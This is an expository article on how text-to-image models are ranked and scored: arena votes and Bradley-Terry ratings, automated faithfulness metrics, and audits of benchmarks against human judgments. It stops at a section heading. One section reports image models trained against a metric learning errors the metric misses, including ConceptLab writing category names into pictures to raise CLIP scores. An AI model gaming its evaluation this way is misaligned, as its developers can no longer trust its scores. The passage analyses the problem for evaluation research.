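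Public arenas collect votes continuously and turn them into rankings. On Arena, formerly LMArena, a visitor types a prompt and sees results from two anonymous models. In *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress*, LMArena tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs". The site reveals the models' names after the vote and counts only votes cast before the names appear.

Arena computes its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and chooses the strengths that best explain all the votes. On the scale used for Elo ratings in chess, the probability that model *A* beats model *B* is

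*P*(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. With a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and *A* wins about 76 percent of pairings. Only differences between ratings matter. On an earlier version of its leaderboard, Artificial Analysis, a testing company that runs another arena, gave GPT Image 2 a rating of 1,339. Its rating later fell to 1,171, but its lead over GPT Image 1.5 only shrank from 74 points to 66.

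OpenAI's models lead both arenas in late 2026. In September, The Rundown AI reported that GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5 Flare held the top two places on Arena's main image board. Their order was unsettled because each had only about 3,000 votes, compared with 78,731 for GPT-Image-2 in third place. On 29 November, Arena (2026) ranked GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst first for art prompts with 1,422 points and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst second with 1,418, a gap that implies the leader would win 50.6 percent of pairings between them. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, whose newest entries date from September, gives GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst 1,195 points and Flare 1,189, a gap smaller than the 9-point margin of error on each score. Sunburst's lead over DALL-E 3, which has 776 points, is far larger than that margin and implies that Sunburst would win about 92 percent of their pairings.

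The two arenas have asked voters different questions. According to *Image Generators in the Arena*, Artificial Analysis supplied the prompts when it launched its arena and asked users which image better reflected the prompt. This is closer to a question about faithfulness than Arena's question about voters' needs, which lets them reward anything they like. But Arena's voters know what they had in mind, while voters who didn't write the prompt can judge the images only against its words.

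Arena has gradually tightened its rules. It lists a model only after the model has received at least 1,000 votes, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the margin of error is still about 22 points either way. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began excluding voters with statistically anomalous patterns in September 2025. In January 2026, it started removing duplicate votes from the image arena and more consistently filtering out answers that reveal a model's identity. In October, it also began counting image votes from sessions with AI agents.

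In February 2026, Arena also introduced a language-model filter that removes about 15 percent of image prompts as noisy or underspecified. Its published examples include a request for a résumé in text form, a description of a video and the words "Random sfw". Filtering raised the scores of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Arena says votes on such prompts blur real differences between models, which is plausible, since someone who wanted a text résumé has little reason to prefer one picture of it over another. But a wider spread of scores doesn't show what the remaining votes measure. If the filter also removes short but genuine requests, it removes the prompts that leave models the most room to apply defaults and add details.

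Developers can also test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under code names, then release the one voters liked best. Arena treats the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct a score that was high by chance, but the developer has still selected the version for its appeal to voters.

As in Gecko, the ranking also depends on the prompts. In January 2026, Qwen-image-2512 was 13th overall on Arena but 6th for portraits.

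### Why a vote mixes beauty with faithfulness

A vote records only which picture won, so a picture that won because it included the bicycle the prompt asked for counts the same as one that won because of its lighting. The mix of reasons behind the votes also changes as models improve, even if voters' priorities stay the same.

Suppose model *A* follows the prompt in 95 percent of its pictures and model *B* in 90 percent, but *B*'s pictures are prettier. Every voter puts faithfulness first and considers beauty only when both pictures are right or both are wrong. If the errors are independent, beauty decides 86 percent of the votes (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10). If *B* wins 60 percent of those, it wins 56 percent of all votes (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.86 × 0.60) and leads by about 43 Elo points, although it makes twice as many errors. If *A* instead failed 40 percent of the time and *B* 80 percent, the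 same voters would choose *A* in 66 percent of votes. Arena rankings therefore become a weaker guide to which model is most faithful as models get better at following prompts.

Real voters are probably less strict. One of Arena's sample prompts describes a Danish village with a bicycle in chipped blue paint, a mud-splattered cat, a cracked windowpane, a frayed scarf over a fence and many other details. Few people will check every item in both pictures before voting when they can see at a glance which picture they think looks better.

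Attractive additions can win votes even when the prompt didn't ask for them. If two pictures both show the requested doctor and red bicycle, but one also has a charming dog, neither contains an error and the voter chooses by taste. A model that regularly adds warm light or an interesting background could therefore gain points without following prompts any better. Votes do discourage additions that people dislike, such as clutter.

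Arenas can fairly be defended as a measure of what pleases visitors. If the person who wrote the prompt likes the dog, the addition did no harm, and a strict faithfulness score would penalise a picture the user liked. But people who are trying out models have less at stake than someone who needs a picture for a leaflet or a repair manual, and may be more forgiving of something they didn't ask for.

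Separate questions can show that the two qualities differ. Otani and colleagues had people rate four models on 1,000 captions for realism and for agreement with the caption:

| Source of the images | Realism (1 to 5) | Agreement with the caption (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 3.55 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 2.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.09 | 4.35 |
| Real photographs | 4.49 | 4.78 |

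LAFITE, CogView2 and GLIDE ranked in opposite orders on realism and agreement with the text. A voter choosing between LAFITE and GLIDE would have had to weigh one quality against the other, and the vote wouldn't have shown how. But Stable Diffusion won on both, so a model can lead an arena and also be the most faithful. The reversal didn't hold on two other sets of prompts, where the first three models did not differ significantly in agreement with the text. Realism is also only a rough stand-in for beauty, since a beautiful painting need not look like a photograph.

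These ratings show that people can judge the qualities separately when asked to, but not how they weigh them in a single vote. A direct test would be to show the same pairs of images to two groups, asking one which picture they prefer and the other which follows the prompt more closely. Adding a dog to half of the pictures would measure how many votes it gains or loses. An arena could also correct for beauty statistically. Arena already extends the Bradley-Terry formula to control for the style of an answer, and could do the same with a separate beauty score for each image. The correction would depend on how accurately that score measures beauty. If raters of beauty also marked down pictures with a missing bicycle, the correction would remove some of the effect of faithfulness along with that of beauty.

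## How automated metrics compute a faithfulness score

Gecko's raters took about 90 seconds per answer, which is too slow for a developer who wants to test every new version of a model on thousands of prompts. Automated metrics replace the raters with other models. A metric's design determines which departures from the prompt can change the score, and most designs don't account for content in the image that the prompt didn't ask for.

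### Similarity between two vectors

The simplest of these metrics began as a way to grade captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to judge machine-written captions of photographs without needing human captions for comparison. Their program puts the words "A photo depicts" before the caption, and CLIP converts the caption and the picture into one vector each, *c* and *v*. The score is

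CLIPScore = 2.5 × max( cos(*c*, *v*), 0 ).

A cosine can be anywhere from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative one, and their values generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches the scores over roughly the range from 0 to 1 without changing which picture scores higher. To evaluate an image generator, researchers use the prompt in place of the caption. The method is fast, processing about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card.

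Suppose a user asks for "three pink pigs" and the model draws four, two of which overlap. If the cosine similarity between the prompt and image embeddings is 0.32, CLIPScore is 0.80, and a reader can't tell from that score that the count is wrong. It is also hard to tell whether 0.80 is good, because *Davidsonian Scene Graph* points out that the same similarity can be low for a realistic picture and high for pixel art. CLIP is also largely insensitive to word order, so a picture with two colours swapped can score almost as well as a correct one.

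### An object detector with rules

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, avoided a single similarity score by using only prompts that a program can check piece by piece. Their 553 prompts follow fixed templates that combine everyday objects with 11 basic colours, numbers from two to four, and four positions. The program checks each picture as follows:

1. An object detector outlines every object it recognises and gives each a confidence. The program keeps those above 0.3. For counting prompts it requires 0.9, because the detector tended to report too many objects when a picture contained several of one kind.
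2. If the prompt gives a number, the program compares it with the number of objects found.
3. If the prompt gives a colour, the program cuts out the object, turns everything around it grey, and has CLIP choose the best match from sentences such as "a photo of a red bicycle" and "a photo of a blue bicycle".
4. If the prompt gives a position, the program compares the centres of the two objects' boxes. One object counts as left of another only if the distance is large enough for the size of the boxes.

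A picture scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. The program averages these scores within each of six tasks and then across the tasks. It also reports which check failed, so a developer can see whether a model has trouble with colours or counting.

For prompts with two objects of different colours, cropping the image and masking the background in grey raised the agreement between CLIP's colour labels and people's from hardly better than chance (a kappa of 0.01) to a kappa of 0.49.

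Fixed rules also produce predictable mistakes. If an object has holes, the background can show through and distort the colour check. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail, because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap too much. A more basic limit is that the detector recognises only the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a large collection of photographs. GenEval can therefore count people, but it cannot detect pigs or count fingers.

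### Questions written from the prompt

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed list of objects with questions, so it can handle almost any prompt. The language model GPT-3 picks out the elements of the prompt, such as "three" and "dogs", and writes two questions about each. For a faithful picture, the answer should be "yes" to the first ("are there three dogs?") and the element itself to the second ("how many dogs are there?", with choices from 1 to 4).

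Next, a text-only model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program discards any question where the model's answer differs from GPT-3's. Finally, a *visual question-answering model*, which takes a picture and a question and returns an answer, answers the remaining questions. The TIFA score is the share it gets right. If there were six questions, two each about the pigs, their colour and their number, our picture of four pigs would fail only the two about number and score 4/6, or 67 percent.

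*Davidsonian Scene Graph*, published later the same year, found several faults in questions of this type. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" tests two things, so a "no" doesn't show which one is missing. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" test the same thing, which gives it double weight. Answers can also be inconsistent, as when a model answers "no" to "is there a motorcycle?" but "yes" to "is the motorcycle blue?"

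In the Davidsonian Scene Graph method, a language model splits the prompt into the smallest claims that can be checked separately, writes one yes-or-no question for each, and records which questions depend on others. For the prompt "a doctor beside a red bicycle", if the answer to "is there a bicycle?" is no, the program skips the questions about whether the bicycle is red and whether the doctor is beside it. When experts checked the questions for 30 prompts, 97.5 percent of this method's questions were unique, compared with 65.4 percent of those from TIFA, an earlier method.

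The score then depends on how the program treats the skipped questions. A picture of a doctor alone satisfies only one of the four atoms in "a doctor beside a red bicycle." It scores 1/4 if skipped questions count as failures and 1/2 if the program leaves them out of the average. Counting them as failures seems right, since the user got neither a red bicycle nor anything beside the doctor. A missing bicycle then lowers the score three times as much as a blue one.

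### One question for the whole prompt

Some prompts are hard to split. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", the Davidsonian method asked "is the someone talking on the phone?", which doesn't identify either person. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, therefore kept the prompt whole. Their metric, VQAScore, uses a single question of the form

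Does this figure show "three pink pigs"? Please answer yes or no.

The score is the probability that the answering model gives to "Yes":

VQAScore = *P*( "Yes" | image, question ).

A probability contains more information than a plain answer, which would be "yes" at both 0.51 and 0.99. This is especially useful when the model is biased. On a difficult test set, the widely used model LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80 percent of the Davidsonian questions whose correct answer was "no". Such a model may still give "yes" a lower probability for the worse of two pictures, even if it would answer "yes" for both.

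VQAScore gives one probability for the whole prompt, so it doesn't show which part of the picture is wrong. A developer who sees the score fall has to find the cause by other means.

### A probability for each atom

Kamath and colleagues combined the two approaches in Soft-TIFA. It has one question per atom, as in the Davidsonian method, but uses the probability of the expected answer instead of the answer itself. The benchmark's prompts come from templates, and the same templates supply the questions, so no language model can forget an atom or invent one. For a prompt with *N* atoms, the two versions of the score are

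arithmetic mean = (*p*₁ + … + *p*_N) / *N*

geometric mean = (*p*₁ × … × *p*_N)^(1/*N*).

The arithmetic mean is supposed to estimate the share of correct atoms, and the geometric mean is supposed to indicate whether the whole picture is correct.

Suppose the answering model gives the picture of four pigs a probability of 0.98 for "pigs", 0.95 for "pink" and, because the pigs overlap and are hard to count, 0.40 for "three". The middle column of this table shows the results. The last column shows the results if the pigs stood apart and the probability for "three" were close to zero.

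| Score | "Three" has probability 0.40 | "Three" has probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of atoms above 0.5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Geometric mean | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Strict rule: every atom must be right | 0 | 0 |

The same mistake can therefore score anything from 0 to 0.78. The geometric mean falls close to zero when the answering model gives one atom a probability near zero, but it hardly differs from the arithmetic mean when that probability is only moderately low. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, a prompt asks for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. The model gave each of the two counts a probability of less than one in a million and each of the other five atoms 0.99, so the arithmetic mean was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

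The geometric mean is easily mistaken for the chance that the whole picture is right. If the atoms were independent, that chance would be the product of their probabilities, which is 0.37 for the original pigs. The geometric mean is the cube root of this product. For ten independent atoms at 0.95 each, the geometric mean is still 0.95, but the chance that all ten are right is only 60 percent.

The same numbers give a range that VQAScore should fall within. The prompt is true of the picture only if all three atoms are, so its probability can't be higher than the lowest of theirs, 0.40. By the rules of probability, it also can't be lower than 0.98 + 0.95 + 0.40 − 2 = 0.33. But the method doesn't force the answering model to be consistent, and it could return 0.80 for the whole prompt while giving the count a low probability when asked about it separately. A developer could use such a gap as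 an easily computed warning that the model has missed part of the prompt or picture.

### Prompts that exclude something

Soft-TIFA's templates contain no negation, but users write prompts such as "three pink pigs and no dogs". Many question-based metrics treat "yes" as the right answer to every question, so a correct picture loses points if one of the questions is "is there a dog?"

Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, address this by having one model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone. Let *p*ᵥ and *p*ₜ be the probabilities of "yes" from the picture and from the prompt, and *q*ᵥ and *q*ₜ those of "no". The question's score is the probability that the two answers agree:

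*a* = *p*ᵥ*p*ₜ + *q*ᵥ*q*ₜ.

If the model puts the probability of a dog at 0.02 based on the prompt and 0.03 based on the picture, the agreement is 0.02 × 0.03 + 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.95. A metric that always treats "yes" as the correct answer would score the same question 0.03. Scoring by agreement raised accuracy from 19 percent, below chance, to 88 percent on a test of choosing the right caption for a photograph from four options, many of them with negations.

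Each question also has a weight, |*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ|, which is close to zero when the prompt doesn't determine the answer. DEPICT takes the weighted average of the question scores, then averages that equally with a VQAScore for the whole prompt.

Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that an assumption influencing both answers can look like agreement. Suppose the prompt is "a doctor" and the question writer asks whether the doctor is wearing a white coat, which the prompt doesn't mention. If the model gives a coat a 90 percent probability based on the prompt and 99 percent based on the image, the question scores 0.89 and has a weight of 0.8. The metric would then reward the image for including a default detail. Ramos and colleagues suggest using different models for the two answers, but this would help only if the second model didn't make the same assumption.

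### Judge models

A vision-language model can also follow written instructions for judging, which makes it more flexible than any of these formulas. In *DynT2I-Eval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give their judge model a prompt, a checklist of the prompt's atoms and two pictures from different image models. They tell it to consider only whether each picture meets the visible requirements and to ignore beauty and style. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, because models can favour a picture for its position. The outcome is a win for either picture or a tie.

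A single comparison is weak evidence about an image model, so the program groups comparisons into batches of 15 prompts. A model's share of a batch is its wins plus half its ties, divided by the number of comparisons. The model wins the batch if its share is above 0.58, loses if it is below 0.42, and otherwise ties. For example, eight wins, five losses and two ties give (8 + 1)/15 = 0.60, which is a win. If one of those wins were a tie instead, the share would be 0.57 and the batch would be a tie.

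Wang and colleagues used other models as judges to rank 12 image models separately on agreement with the prompt and on aesthetics. The two rankings were quite different. FLUX.2-klein-9B ranked first for agreement and ninth for aesthetics, while FLUX.1-Krea-dev ranked fourth for agreement and first for aesthetics.

Comparison produces only a relative result. Two pictures should tie whether both show four pigs or both show three, so a developer who wants to know how often a model draws the right number still needs an absolute score.

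### Why an unrequested dog doesn't count

Suppose the picture of the four pigs also contains a dog. The three questions still concern only the pigs, their color and their number. If the answers don't change, every result in the table's middle column stays the same, from the hard share of 2/3 to the strict result of 0. A picture with exactly three pink pigs and a dog could get full marks.

This follows from how the question-based metrics define faithfulness. Hu and colleagues took the idea for TIFA from tests of text summaries, and their method in effect treats the prompt as a summary of the picture. A summary may leave things out, so extra content in the picture does not count as an error. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* explicitly calls for questions that cover "all contents of the prompt, and only the contents of the prompt". That rule sensibly prevents a language model from inventing requirements,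 but it also rules out a question about the dog.

Comparing TIFA with human ratings was unlikely to reveal the problem, because Hu and colleagues told their raters to base scores on how many elements of the prompt were missing or misrepresented. The raters therefore had no reason to deduct points for a dog that the prompt didn't mention either.

The dog can still affect the scores by accident. If the picture has only two pigs and the answering model mistakes the dog for a third, the dog would raise the score. CLIPScore can rise or fall because the image vector represents the whole picture. VQAScore can also change, although the correct answer to its question is still "yes" when a picture shows three pink pigs and a dog.

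Some additions count against a picture because a question covers them. The fourth pig does, since the prompt gives a number. V-Score, a metric by Ma and colleagues for figurative prompts, includes a question about whether the picture wrongly shows the thing used for comparison. One can write that question in advance for the island "shaped like a fat dragon" because the prompt mentions a dragon. But the pigs prompt gives no reason to ask about an added dog rather than a tractor or a rainbow.

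To detect additions in general, a metric would need two things that the question-based methods lack:

- *A list of what the picture contains.* GenEval comes close, because its detector looks for all 80 kinds of object and may well find the dog. The scoring rules then ignore it. A vision-language model could describe more than 80 kinds of thing, but it might overlook some or report others that aren't there.
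- *A rule for what the prompt permits.* Mud and a fence are surely fine in a picture of pigs, and a farmer probably is. A dog is harder to classify, since many farms have one.

Existing metrics estimate *recall*, the share of the requested content that appears in the picture. They do not measure *precision*, the share of the picture's content that the prompt requests or permits. Precision depends on how finely one divides the picture. If the list of contents is pigs, mud, a fence and a dog, and only the dog is not permitted, precision is 75 percent. Listing 16 more permitted details, such as ears, tails, puddles and fence posts, raises it to 95 percent, although the picture has not changed. Counting the unexpected items would be less misleading than reporting a percentage.

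DEPICT shows why the rule is difficult to automate. If someone added the question "is there a dog?", the model would have to answer it from the words "three pink pigs". If it gave yes and no equal probabilities, the question would have a weight of zero and the dog would not affect the score. A confident "no" would penalise the dog, but the same reasoning would also penalise the fence. The model would need to distinguish what a prompt excludes from what it doesn't mention.

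People make this distinction without being told to. In an example from *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, the prompt asked for a sign that says "no dogs". When asked whether the sign said "no dogs", people took the question to mean only those words and answered no, but the answering model answered yes.

### Errors in the questions and answers

Even for requested content, a score's accuracy depends on the models that produce it, and the first source of error is the model that writes the questions. When people checked 1,000 of TIFA's filtered questions, they found only 7 unreasonable, but most of TIFA's prompts are simple. Negation is harder. Ramos and colleagues tried a question-writing model that first splits the prompt into atoms, as the Davidsonian method does, and it found no atoms in 47 percent of the negated captions. Some questions also can't be answered from a picture, such as whether the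 enclosure belongs to the giraffes when the prompt describes a group of giraffes in "their enclosure".

Answering models make more mistakes. mPLUG, the one Hu and colleagues recommended, matched people's answers on 84.5 percent of TIFA's questions. TIFA has about six questions per prompt, so if the errors were independent, mPLUG would answer all six correctly only 36 percent of the time. These errors have a limited effect on an average over thousands of questions, but many perfect pictures would fail under a rule that requires every answer to be right.

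Newer answering models are better but still uneven. With Qwen3-VL as the answering model, four recent image models averaged 31.4 percent on atoms with verbs, such as one animal chasing another. Human raters gave an average of 65.0 percent for the same kind of atom. A developer who relied on the automatic score would conclude that image models are much worse at drawing actions than they are.

A bias towards "yes" makes bad image models score almost as well as good ones. Suppose an answering model answers "yes" to 95 percent of the questions for which that is correct and to 80 percent of those for which it is wrong. An image model that gets half of all atoms right would then score 87.5 percent, and one that gets 90 percent right would score 93.5 percent, reducing a real difference of 40 points to 6.

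Judge models can make all of these errors at once, since they read the prompt, inspect the pictures and weigh the results in a single step. A checklist helps them read the prompt more reliably, but it has to match the prompt. Wang and colleagues derive both from the same list of requirements, but a language model rewrites that list as natural text to produce the prompt, and it could change a requirement without changing the checklist. Judges may also consider beauty even when told to ignore it. Kamath and colleagues warn against closed judges such as GPT-4o because the company that runs one can change or withdraw it, and then nobody can reproduce the scores.

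### Training against the metric

These errors become more serious when a developer uses a metric to train an image model and then reports the model's score on it. Hu and colleagues suggested that TIFA, at 1.6 seconds per picture, was fast enough to serve as a training signal, though they did not try it. Training favors pictures that score higher, whether they are better or the answering model has made a mistake.

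Suppose an image model gets 30 percent of its pictures right, and the metric accepts all of these plus 10 percent of the wrong ones. The model's score is 30 + 7 = 37 percent. After training, 40 percent are right, but the model has also learned to produce errors that the metric misses, so the metric now accepts 30 percent of the wrong pictures. The score is 40 + 18 = 58 percent, a gain of 21 points, although the share of correct pictures rose by only 10 points.

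The figures are invented, but such shortcuts exist. For example, before its developers limited the CLIP similarity scores, ConceptLab could raise them by writing the category's name in the picture.

A metric that checks only requested content also gives no warning when training spreads additions, as in the experiment with the planted sunsets.

Changing the prompts regularly is a partial remedy. Wang and colleagues argue that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to any fixed set of public prompts. Their system therefore combines pieces of 14,845 long image descriptions into new prompts, with about a trillion possible combinations. This makes memorising prompts pointless, but it does not help if the image model has learned to exploit the judge's errors, because the same judge will be just as prone to those errors on new prompts.

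Grading a model with a different metric from the one used in training is a better check, as long as the two metrics make different mistakes. If a model's TIFA score rises by 20 points and its GenEval score doesn't move, the gain may be an artefact of TIFA's question-answering model. But if two metrics check only for requested content, neither would detect an unrequested dog, so their agreement would not be evidence that the model had stopped adding things.

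## Benchmarks of requested content and of facts, checked against people

A benchmark combines a metric with a set of prompts so that every image model takes the same test. Its scores are useful only if they mostly match people's judgments of the same images. Researchers usually check this when they publish a benchmark, then rely on the benchmark for years while image models change.

### The audit of GenEval

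When GenEval was released in 2023, its results matched human raters' judgments on 83 percent of images, and on 91 percent of those where the raters were unanimous. It became a standard way to report progress, and many papers announced gains of only 2 or 3 points. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published an audit that examined whether the scores were still accurate enough to measure such small gains.

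They ran all 553 prompts through eight image models, then ran six of the models again with rewritten prompts. Three people judged each image, for a total of 23,226 judgements, and the majority decided. The raters answered separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that they would be less likely to mark down a faithful image for being ugly. All three agreed on 85 percent of the images. This table shows the percentage of images that GenEval and the human raters accepted:

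| Model | GenEval | People | Gap | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | – | – |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
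| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's score was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. With rewritten prompts, it also ranked Qwen-Image first and Gemini fourth, while people ranked them the other way round. The four highest human scores are within 2 points of each other, so these prompts can hardly separate the best models any more, even when people judge the images.

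### Why the gap grew

Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap *benchmark drift*. GenEval's object detector was trained on COCO photographs, in which a dining table is usually seen from above, with chairs or people around it. The detector recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one generated by Bagel, a 2025 model, as a bench, so GenEval counted the dining table as missing.

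In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 images from their own system that GenEval had failed, and it accepted 190 of them. GenEval had reported, for example, that a stop sign was missing or that a green tennis racket was brown. GPT-5.5 accepted all 16 of the images that had failed a test for two objects, but only 29 of the 41 that had failed a test for a single object's colour. This check covers only images that GenEval failed, so it doesn't show how often GenEval fails a correct image or passes a wrong one. GPT-5.5 also makes mistakes when judging images.

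The gap would have grown somewhat even if the detector had worked equally well on old and new images. GenEval loses points when it fails correct images and gains points when it passes wrong ones, and better models produce fewer wrong images for it to pass. Suppose that it always failed 20 percent of correct images and passed 19 percent of wrong ones. If people accept a share *h* of a model's images, GenEval would then report

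0.80*h* + 0.19(1 − *h*).

This gives 44.9 percent for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 53.5 for SDXL and 75.8 for Gemini, all within half a point of the real scores. But it gives 75.4 for Qwen-Image, which scored 81.4. People rated Qwen-Image and Gemini almost equally, so the detector almost certainly does worse on Gemini's images than on Qwen-Image's. The unfamiliar look of newer pictures therefore explains part of the drift, but probably not all of it.

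*UniEvo-VL* (2026), a paper on training image models with a critic's feedback, warns against assuming that a model scoring below 95 on GenEval falls equally short in correctness. GenEval can still detect a large improvement in a single model. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, the same change raised a model's pass rate by 9.2 points under GenEval and by 7.7 points under a modern judge model.

### GenEval 2

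Kamath and colleagues designed GenEval 2 to be harder than GenEval. Each of its 800 prompts contains 3 to 10 atoms, with 100 prompts for each number of atoms. Templates combine 40 objects, half of them from outside COCO, with 18 attributes, 9 relations and numbers from two to seven. One of the 10-atom prompts is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants".

For half of the benchmark, a human rater marked which atoms each image got right. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, getting 85.3 percent of the atoms right but only 35.8 percent of the images completely right. If errors were independent, a model with 85.3 percent of atoms correct would get every atom right on 62 percent of prompts with three atoms, 20 percent of those with ten, and 38 percent overall, which is close to the measured result. But accuracy varied by type of atom. Qwen-Image drew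 the right objects 99 percent of the time but got their relative positions right only 60 percent of the time.

To compare metrics with these human labels, the team used the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = *P*(*s*₊ > *s*₋) + ½ *P*(*s*₊ = *s*₋),

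where *s*₊ is the correct image's score and *s*₋ the incorrect one's. Guessing gives 50 percent. Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean reached 94.5 percent, VQAScore 92.4 percent and TIFA 91.6 percent, all with Qwen3-VL answering the questions. On images from the original prompts, VQAScore was nearly level with Soft-TIFA, at 93.5 against 94.2 percent. It fell further behind on images from rewritten prompts, at 90.5 against 94.4 percent.

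AUROC measures only whether a metric puts images in the right order, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Soft-TIFA overstated the share of completely correct images for all eight models, because its geometric mean gives partial credit to images that fail the strict rule. Gemini, for example, scored 44.6, while people accepted 31.0 percent of its images.

Question-answering models also drift. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three judge models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each agreed well with people about image models older than itself, but less well about newer ones. Newer image models may also make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to detect. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people declined less, perhaps because a question about one atom is easier to answer when the picture looks unfamiliar, but the team doesn't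 rule out later drift.

Published results from 2026 depend heavily on whether a system is allowed to check its output. *UniEvo-VL* scored 35.5 on the geometric-mean version of Soft-TIFA with GPT-5.6-Luna as the critic, up from 33.0 before training. With a critic from the Qwen-VL family, the same method did not improve the score. Mun, Cho and Ok got 34.2 from a single attempt by FLUX.2-Klein-9B and 71.5 after adding their refinement loop. The loop turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements, checks each picture against the list, and then either edits the picture or generates a new one. It ran the image model an average of 13.6 times per prompt.

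The scores of 71.5 and 35.5 are not percentages of completely correct images, so they can't be compared directly with the human result of 35.8 percent. The loop also works towards a checklist much like the benchmark's. In a repeat on 240 of the prompts with five random seeds, the score rose from 35.7 to 65.9, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But in that test Qwen3-VL-32B both helped run the loop and scored the results, so some of its mistakes could have counted in the loop's favour.

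### Fresh prompts and fresh questions

Wang and colleagues used their prompt generator, DynT2I-Eval, to draw four sets of 500 prompts and test how well tuning to one set carries over to the others. They tried 26 combinations of sampling settings on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and chose the one with the highest VQAScore on one set. On the other three sets, that combination ranked 22nd out of 26 on average and kept at most 14 percent of its lead over the default settings. Its score on the first set therefore overstated how well it would do on new prompts, but picking the highest scorer out of 26 would produce a drop by chance even if no combination suited the first set in particular.

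Wang and colleagues also compared their judge with people on 150 pairs of images. The judge's verdicts on agreement with the prompt matched people's for 84.7 percent of the pairs. A different model judged aesthetics and matched people's verdicts for 76.0 percent.

In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) vary the questions instead of the prompts. They trained small judge models on 250,000 examples from a much larger one, Qwen3-VL-235B, without human ratings. The judges write their own questions for any prompt and image. Half of the score comes from agreement with the prompt and half from visual quality, such as whether objects have plausible shapes and textures.

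The team compared 14 evaluation methods with human ratings on several existing datasets. This table shows some of the Spearman correlations, which are 1 if the metric and the raters put the images in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

| Metric | TIFA images | GenAI-Bench images | GenEval images | RichHF images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
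| Soft-TIFA | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| DynEval, 4 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

No metric is best on all four sets. VQAScore beats Soft-TIFA on two of them, although Soft-TIFA did better on GenEval 2's own prompts. A metric's agreement with people therefore depends partly on the images and ratings used to test it. On the GenEval images, GenEval's own detector scored only 0.48, lower than VQAScore, Soft-TIFA or DynEval.

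DynEval's results are good for a small model, but its score combines alignment with the prompt and image quality. A picture with every requested object and a distorted hand can score the same as an otherwise flawless picture that lacks a requested object. A developer who wants to measure faithfulness would have to use only the alignment half of the score.

### Benchmarks that diagnose particular failures

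*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tests five image models on prompts written for 27 specific kinds of failure, to help developers find out what to fix. To check for "three dogs", it asks a vision-language model the open question "How many dogs are there?" A language model then compares the answer with the prompt and returns a verdict, a score and an explanation. In one example, the explanation was that the image model had added the words "story" and "art" to the text on a welcome sign. *FineGRAIN* also tests the vision-language models, since any failure they miss would be left out of the final score.

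*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead labels ordinary prompts by the skills they test, such as "negation" or "attribute binding", so that developers can compare scores across skills. It has 4,000 prompts, half in Chinese and half in English, and half of the prompts in each language are about drawing text. About 20 percent of the English prompts for general images test negation, far more than in a benchmark built from COCO objects and colours would. The team collected the Chinese and English prompts separately to reflect how each group of users writes, so a model's scores in the two languages differ partly because the prompts are different.

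### Judging images in pairs

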